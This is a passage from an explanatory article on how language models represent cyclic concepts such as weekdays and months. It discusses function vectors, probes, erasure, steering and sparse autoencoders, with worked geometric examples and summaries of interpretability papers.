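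They added this vector to the activation at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translations, adding it at layer 9 of 28 raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores.

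Another task was "next item", with pairs from the weekdays, months, letters and numbers. The team lists a few of GPT-J's answers to prompts containing only the word.

| Word in the prompt | GPT-J alone | With the next-item vector | With the previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| January | January | February | December |
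| December | December | January | November |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

In selected examples, the same next-item vector works on both sides of the wrap-around. Todd and colleagues show overall accuracy only as curves, for GPT-J and three sizes of Llama 2, and describe a significant improvement over the models without the vector. They don't report accuracy separately for the wrap-around cases, which make up only a small share of the items.

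Todd and colleagues argued that function vectors can't be translations between words, because the repeated steps around a cycle would have to add up to zero. They also found that a function vector has almost no effect when they add it about two thirds of the way through the network or later. A vector that moved a word's position directly should still work near the end, so the layers after the addition must help produce the answer.

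The vector's effect on output words also depends on the prompt. The vector for capitals raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 when the prompt named South Africa, and raised "Damascus" by 4.9 when it named Syria. In the same two prompts, "London" rose by only 1.3 and 2.2. A fixed vector added just before the readout would change a given word's score by roughly the same amount in every prompt, and the proof against translations relies on that property.

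Later papers have changed how these vectors are found and raised doubts about how widely they work. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) repeated the procedure on newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, choosing the heads separately for each task. Function vectors could transfer tasks to prompts without examples, but not in Gemma 3. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the extraction from worked examples to other kinds of prompt, so it could be applied to questions such as "What day is three days after Tuesday?" *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces the search over scrambled prompts with a measurement that needs only one model run per prompt.

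### Moving the activation without moving the day

Adding a function vector translates the model's state, because it moves the activation by the same vector whatever word is in the prompt. This doesn't make "next day" a translation of the concept, which would require one vector to take every day's representation to the next day's.

A small example shows how the first can happen without the second. Suppose an activation holds four numbers, two for the day's position on a circle of radius 1 and two for the shift's position on another. A shift of zero is at (1, 0) and a shift of three is at (−0.9010, 0.4339). To change the shift from zero to three, we add the same vector for every day:

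$$(0,\ 0,\ -1.9010,\ 0.4339).$$

The day's own coordinates don't change. The next layer then multiplies the two positions according to the angle-addition formulas to get the answer's position. For Tuesday, the answer moves from Tuesday to Friday, a change of (−1.5245, −1.2157). For Saturday, it moves from Saturday to Tuesday, a change of (0.8460, 1.7567). The same added vector moved the two answers in nearly opposite directions.

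Llama-3.1-8B appears to have a similar arrangement just before layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues could swap the shift without changing the starting day. If the part of the activation that holds the shift doesn't vary with the starting day, replacing "three" with "five" means adding the same vector to the activation for every prompt.

It isn't clear what the next-item vector triggers in GPT-J. It might lead a successor head in a later layer to attend to "Sunday" and add the vector for "Monday". In that case, one added vector would select the relation and one matrix would carry it out. Neither Todd and colleagues nor Gould and colleagues tested this.

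Function vectors for tasks can also form parallelograms. Todd and colleagues took the function vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, against 15% with a function vector extracted directly and 32% with a ten-example prompt. The same construction for opposites reached only 7%. So a translation can sometimes switch a task from the first item to the last, even if the task itself is not a translation.

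### Vectors added near the output

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something closer to the parallelogram model. They applied GPT-2 Medium's readout after each layer to see which word ranked highest. For the question about Poland's capital, the top word was "Poland" in the middle layers, then "Warsaw" at layer 19 of 24, after that layer's feed-forward part added its output.

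The team took such output vectors from one prompt and used them to replace the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 on another. The new prompts repeated a sequence of random words ending in, for example, "China", so that the model would predict "China" next, and they didn't mention capitals. With the vector from the Poland question, the top answer became "Beijing". Across each set of words, the correct answer came first for 21.3% of countries, 53.5% of words to capitalise and 7.8% of verbs to put in the past tense. The correct answer's average rank also improved, for example from about tenth to about third for capitals. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalising but less well for the other two tasks.

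These vectors act later than function vectors, with fewer nonlinear steps before the readout, so the proof against translations should apply to them more directly. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism works only for one-to-one relations, in which each word has its own answer. "Next day" is one-to-one, so by that criterion alone the mechanism should work for it. But according to the proof, a vector that acts only through the readout should give the wrong answer for at least one day. A next-item vector that failed only on Sunday would support both accounts.

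Two features of the experiment make a clean test difficult. Attention in layers 18 to 23 was still running, so the layers after the vector were not strictly linear. The team also replaced several feed-forward outputs at once, which removed their usual contributions. A test on weekdays would need to add the vector after the last layer and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Held-out days and untrained shifts

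The matrix and the added vector make different predictions about cases that researchers leave out when they estimate them.

| Form of the relation | A day left out of the estimate | A shift left out of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One translation between days | At least one day must go wrong | Repeats the same step, so the error grows |
| Rotation of a weekday circle | Correct | Correct, if the angle is proportional to the shift |
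| Affine map fitted in many dimensions | No reliable prediction | No prediction, because each shift needs its own matrix |
| Successor head | Depends on what the model learned in training | Covers only a shift of one |
| Function vector | Correct, if later layers can already do the task | Depends on how the model represents the shift |

The third row can fail even when the days look like a good circle. Suppose researchers fit an affine map to the six steps from Monday to Sunday and leave out the step from Sunday to Monday. If the days form a regular heptagon in a plane, only one map fits, and it sends Sunday to Monday. In six dimensions, many maps fit. For the invented week of scores from the previous section, of all the maps that fit the six steps exactly, the one whose matrix has the smallest sum of squared entries sends Sunday to a point equally close to Tuesday and Sunday. Monday is only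 the third closest. Projecting the days onto the plane of the largest circle first would fix this, provided that researchers find that plane without using the held-out day.

Applying a successor head's matrix twice should not give "two days after". Gould and colleagues found that the head takes words in the form that the early layers produce and gives its answer in the form that the unembedding matrix uses. If the first multiplication turns Monday into Tuesday, there is therefore no reason to expect the second to turn Tuesday into Wednesday. The model would have to convert the first answer back to the input form or use a different method, as Llama-3.1-8B does when it adds the shift in layer 18.

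The Sunday result for function vectors is encouraging but isn't a strict held-out test, because the next-item vector is an average over many prompts, some of which may have included the Sunday-Monday pair. Researchers could build the vector from the other weekday pairs and then test it on Sunday. If the vector only selects the task, the model's output should still be Monday.

New shifts are harder. Doubling the next-item vector makes it longer, but nothing in the method ensures that a longer vector produces a larger shift. Extrapolating from the vectors for "three days after" and "four days after" to "five days after" would work if the shifts lay on a straight line. But on the number circles in Llama-3.1-8B, the step from three to four points in a different direction from the step from four to five. If the shifts are arranged the same way, no single translation would take each shift to the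 next, just as none takes each day to the next.

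## What do circular concepts do to methods that look for single directions?

If the weekdays lie on a circle, a single direction can still pick out Monday, but it can't put the days in order, erase the weekday from an activation or move every day forward by one. Whether this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and Engels and colleagues changed the title of their paper because of that question.

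### Two meanings of "linear"

The paper first appeared in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, responded that July in a note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition in his and his colleagues' 2022 work on superposition combined two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linear here means that when two features are present, their vectors add, and when a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

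Olah argues that whether the vectors of different features add matters more than whether each feature has only one dimension. If some features have several dimensions, researchers can keep most of their methods with small changes. If the vectors don't add, researchers will have to reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

A circular feature can meet both conditions. Under the scaling condition, a stronger "Monday" lies farther out on the same ray, and only a change of angle changes the day. The condition would fail if a vector twice as long as Monday's represented Tuesday. The weekday points in GPT-2 fit the condition, because their circle widens as the feature gets stronger.

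There was also a case for the original title, because the 2022 definition gave each feature one direction, and researchers designed SAEs and many steering methods around that definition. Engels and colleagues now agree with Olah about the mathematics. A footnote in the published version explains that the circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and "non-linear" only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

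It is still unclear whether the weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional ones. Olah points out that each ray from the centre has a fixed meaning and works like a one-dimensional feature, so a full circle amounts to infinitely many of them, none more basic than the rest. He suggests testing for continuity. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single two-dimensional feature.

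### Superposition with planes as well as lines

Engels and colleagues also revised the superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of many rarely active features along nearly perpendicular directions. Their version is

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix with one column for each number. In the original version, each $f_i$ is a single number and each $V_i$ a single vector. For the weekdays, $f_i$ could be $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ gives the day and $r$ the strength of the feature. Each feature must be irreducible, and any two features must occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from the other is at most a small number $\delta$.

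We can always rewrite a two-dimensional feature as two one-dimensional ones, so the original hypothesis could describe the same activations. But that hypothesis allows the values of the two features to depend on each other in any way. The revised version puts such dependence inside a feature.

Features with more dimensions take up more room. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d$. Engels and colleagues prove that this also holds for planes and larger subspaces, but their construction divides the exponent by the square of the features' dimension, so for planes it is a quarter as large. There is a wide gap between the number they can construct and the most their proof allows. If the true maximum is close to the number they construct, they argue, a model would benefit greatly from giving each feature as few dimensions as possible.

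### One direction can detect a day but not order the week

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant. On a regular heptagon of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), the first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. A probe can pick out any other day the same way, because a straight line can cut off any corner of the heptagon.

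A line can also separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Of the 126 ways to choose some but not all of the seven days, a line can separate the chosen days from the others in 42, which are the ones where the chosen days are consecutive.

Suppose researchers number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and train a linear probe to predict the number from the two coordinates. The best possible probe gives these answers.

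| Day | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.0 |

The probe puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday, so its direction does not count through the week, although the 66% of the variance it explains might suggest that it does. The error is easy to miss if the examples cover only Monday to Friday, because one direction puts those five days in order, at −0.97, −0.78, 0, 0.78 and 0.97. On that direction, Saturday falls back to 0.43 and Sunday to −0.43.

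With full activations the problem is the opposite. There can be enough dimensions for some direction to fit any numbering exactly, even a shuffled one, as with fitted affine maps. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on shuffled numbers. If the probe fits those equally well, the first result is not evidence that the activations encode order.

### Letting the probe choose what to predict

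A better approach is to let the data determine which functions of the day a linear probe can read. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does this for concepts in general. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. His Manifold Probe learns the target function $f$ together with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\big)^2$$

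plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. Here $x_i$ is an activation and $z_i$ is the value of the concept, such as the year a song came out. The function must average zero and have a variance of 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would fit perfectly. The method then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. Finally it uses regression to find the direction $u_k$ in which each function $f_k$ moves the activation. The sum $u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \dots$ traces the shape.

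If the days formed an ideal heptagon, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine of the day's angle, and no third function would be predictable. The day's number isn't a linear combination of those two, so the ordinary probe stopped at 66%.

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, but did not test it on weekdays. At layer 16, the most predictable function of time was close to the year itself, so the year can be read from one direction. But other functions of time were also predictable, and after a rotation that made them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades. On held-out titles, the five rotated functions had $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44. A successful one-direction probe for the year would therefore have missed part of what the model represents about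 time.

The method needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models, and it assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Weekdays would also give it little variation to use, because a function of seven values can vary in only six independent ways once its average is fixed.

### Erasing Monday leaves the week

A probe shows only that an activation contains a concept. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) lists amnesic probing among the methods for testing whether a model uses the concept. In this method, researchers remove the concept from the activation and check whether the output changes. The simplest way to remove it is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction.

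On the heptagon, removing Monday's direction leaves only the vertical coordinate. From Monday to Sunday, the values are 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, so all seven days are still distinct. Monday now lies between the other days, and no single threshold separates it from them. A linear probe for Monday would therefore fail, and the erasure would seem to have worked. But a later layer with a few nonlinear units could still identify Monday by detecting values close to zero. If the model's answers didn't change, researchers might wrongly conclude that it had never used the weekday.

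Erasing "Monday" also moves other days closer together. The distance between Tuesday and Wednesday falls from 0.87 to 0.19, as does the distance between Saturday and Sunday, so a model might begin to confuse Tuesday with Wednesday. Removing all the weekday information requires removing the whole plane, and in a real model more than a plane, because the ring bends into other dimensions.

### Steering to a day and steering by a day

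Steering vectors are often made by subtracting one representation from another. On the weekday heptagon, though, adding "Tuesday minus Monday" gives exactly the next day only if you start from Monday, because each of the 42 ordered pairs of different days has its own vector. On a regular twelve-sided figure of months, some pairs share a vector, but the same vector can move one month forward and another back. The vector from January to February, for example, is also the vector from August to July.

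One vector per target day can be enough if later layers read only the angle, because the result then doesn't have to land on the circle. Adding Tuesday's own position, multiplied by at least 2.25, to any day gives a point closer in angle to Tuesday than to any other day. That point can be more than three times as far from the centre as a normal day. Engels and colleagues found that the angle determined the day in Mistral 7B, so a single vector may work there, but they tested only out to twice the normal radius.

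Modell steers in this way, with one vector for each target year. He adds $100\,\hat\phi(z)$ to the activation, where $\hat\phi(z)$ is the point on the fitted curve for year $z$. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he tried 70 target years at each of Llama 2's 32 layers. The steering had some success in moving answers towards the target year. It worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. It rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

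### What sparse autoencoders make of a circle

Engels and colleagues tested SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. The first SAE had only two dictionary vectors. An SAE can't put negative weights on its vectors, so two vectors can reach only the wedge between them. The SAE learned a constant offset that moved this wedge to cover the circle, and it needed both vectors for every point. The second SAE had ten vectors, which spread out around the circle so that only some of them were active for each point.

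No set of ten directions is the natural choice, because rotating all of them by the same angle would reconstruct the circle just as well. Two training runs could therefore produce different features from the same data. If the days formed seven tight clusters instead of an even circle, one vector per day would be the obvious choice.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of vectors spans the whole shape, as two would for a circle. In shattering, each vector covers its own stretch of the shape, where the others stay off. In dilution, many overlapping vectors together represent the shape.

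They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added SAE vectors one at a time and measured how much of the shape the vectors could rebuild together. The share kept rising well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs mostly diluted the shapes, spreading each over more vectors than it has dimensions. For weekdays, different vectors responded to different days. For years, some responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

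Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some known problems with SAEs, including instability and poor steering. A vector that covers one stretch of a curve looks arbitrary on its own, and steering along it pushes the activation off the curve. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test how much of either problem comes from curved shapes.

They also question the search that found the weekday circle. It groups SAE vectors by cosine similarity, but vectors that belong to one shape need not be similar. On a flat circle, seven evenly spaced vectors have a similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, above the cutoff of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral. Five evenly spaced vectors would have a similarity of only 0.31, so the search would split them up.

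Bhalla and colleagues instead estimate whether the two vectors in each pair tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active and for all the other vectors. In a very small test, with three vectors each for weekdays, colours and temperature, this method grouped the vectors correctly, while cosine similarity did not. When they ran the method without supervision, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, but they don't mention a weekday group.

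A dictionary could instead contain planes from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes dictionaries made of blocks of several vectors each. A circle spans two dimensions, so a block needs two vectors to represent it, even though one angle specifies each point. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) compares blocks with grouping SAE vectors after training, using artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. Single SAE vectors recovered the features with an $R^2$ of 0.36, grouped SAE vectors reached up to 0.65, and blocks reached 0.77. The artificial data follow the assumptions behind the blocks, so features may be harder to recover from real activations.

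Single features can still form a ring together. The informal experiment that found an uneven weekday ring in Gemma-2-2b also used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. The transcoder's features gave a cleaner ring than the activations did, though subtracting the average from both removed much of the difference. After this subtraction, neighbouring days had positive cosine similarities in the transcoder's features and all other pairs had negative ones, a pattern that was less regular in the activations.

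### Are seven separate directions enough?

If the weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, one direction per day may be an adequate description, because nothing between Monday and Tuesday needs its own direction. A probe can detect each day, an SAE can give each day its own vector, and a long enough steering vector can set each day. Olah's continuity test also supports the view that the days are separate states in Llama-3.1-8B, where changing the hour of the day barely moved the activation around the ring.

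The ring is compatible with this description. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that one-dimensional features can produce curved shapes because they tend to be active together. Suppose each day has its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, and "Monday" activates the Monday feature at strength 1 and the Sunday and Tuesday features at 0.5, with the other days following the same pattern. The activation vectors for the seven days then form a ring in calendar order, and the plane of that ring holds 81% of their variance.

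But a list of seven features leaves out the order of the days, so it is the same for all 360 possible orders around a circle. Jake Mendel made this objection in 2024 in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. He argues that even someone with a perfect list of a model's features and the inputs that activate them could not build a working copy of its activations if they put the feature vectors in the wrong places. He finds the order of the weekdays more interesting than their similarity or their shared subspace.

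Mendel thinks such structure is probably common, and that researchers noticed the circles first because they are easy to plot and already familiar from modular addition. He considers three possibilities: a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory added to superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition. Karkada and colleagues have since derived the order of the months from word counts, which supports the second possibility, at least for word vectors.

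The order also affects what happens when researchers edit a model. Erasing Monday's direction from the heptagon moves Thursday and Friday by 0.90 of the radius, more than the distance between neighbouring days. If the seven directions were perpendicular, erasing Monday would leave the other six days unchanged. Researchers could test this by erasing one day's direction and checking the model's answers about the other six.

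The case for separate directions is also weaker for other concepts. Karkada and colleagues found the 365 dates of the year on a curve in word vectors, and representing each date separately would take 365 directions. Release years are continuous, and Modell's curve gives a steering vector for every point in time, including those between the values in his data.
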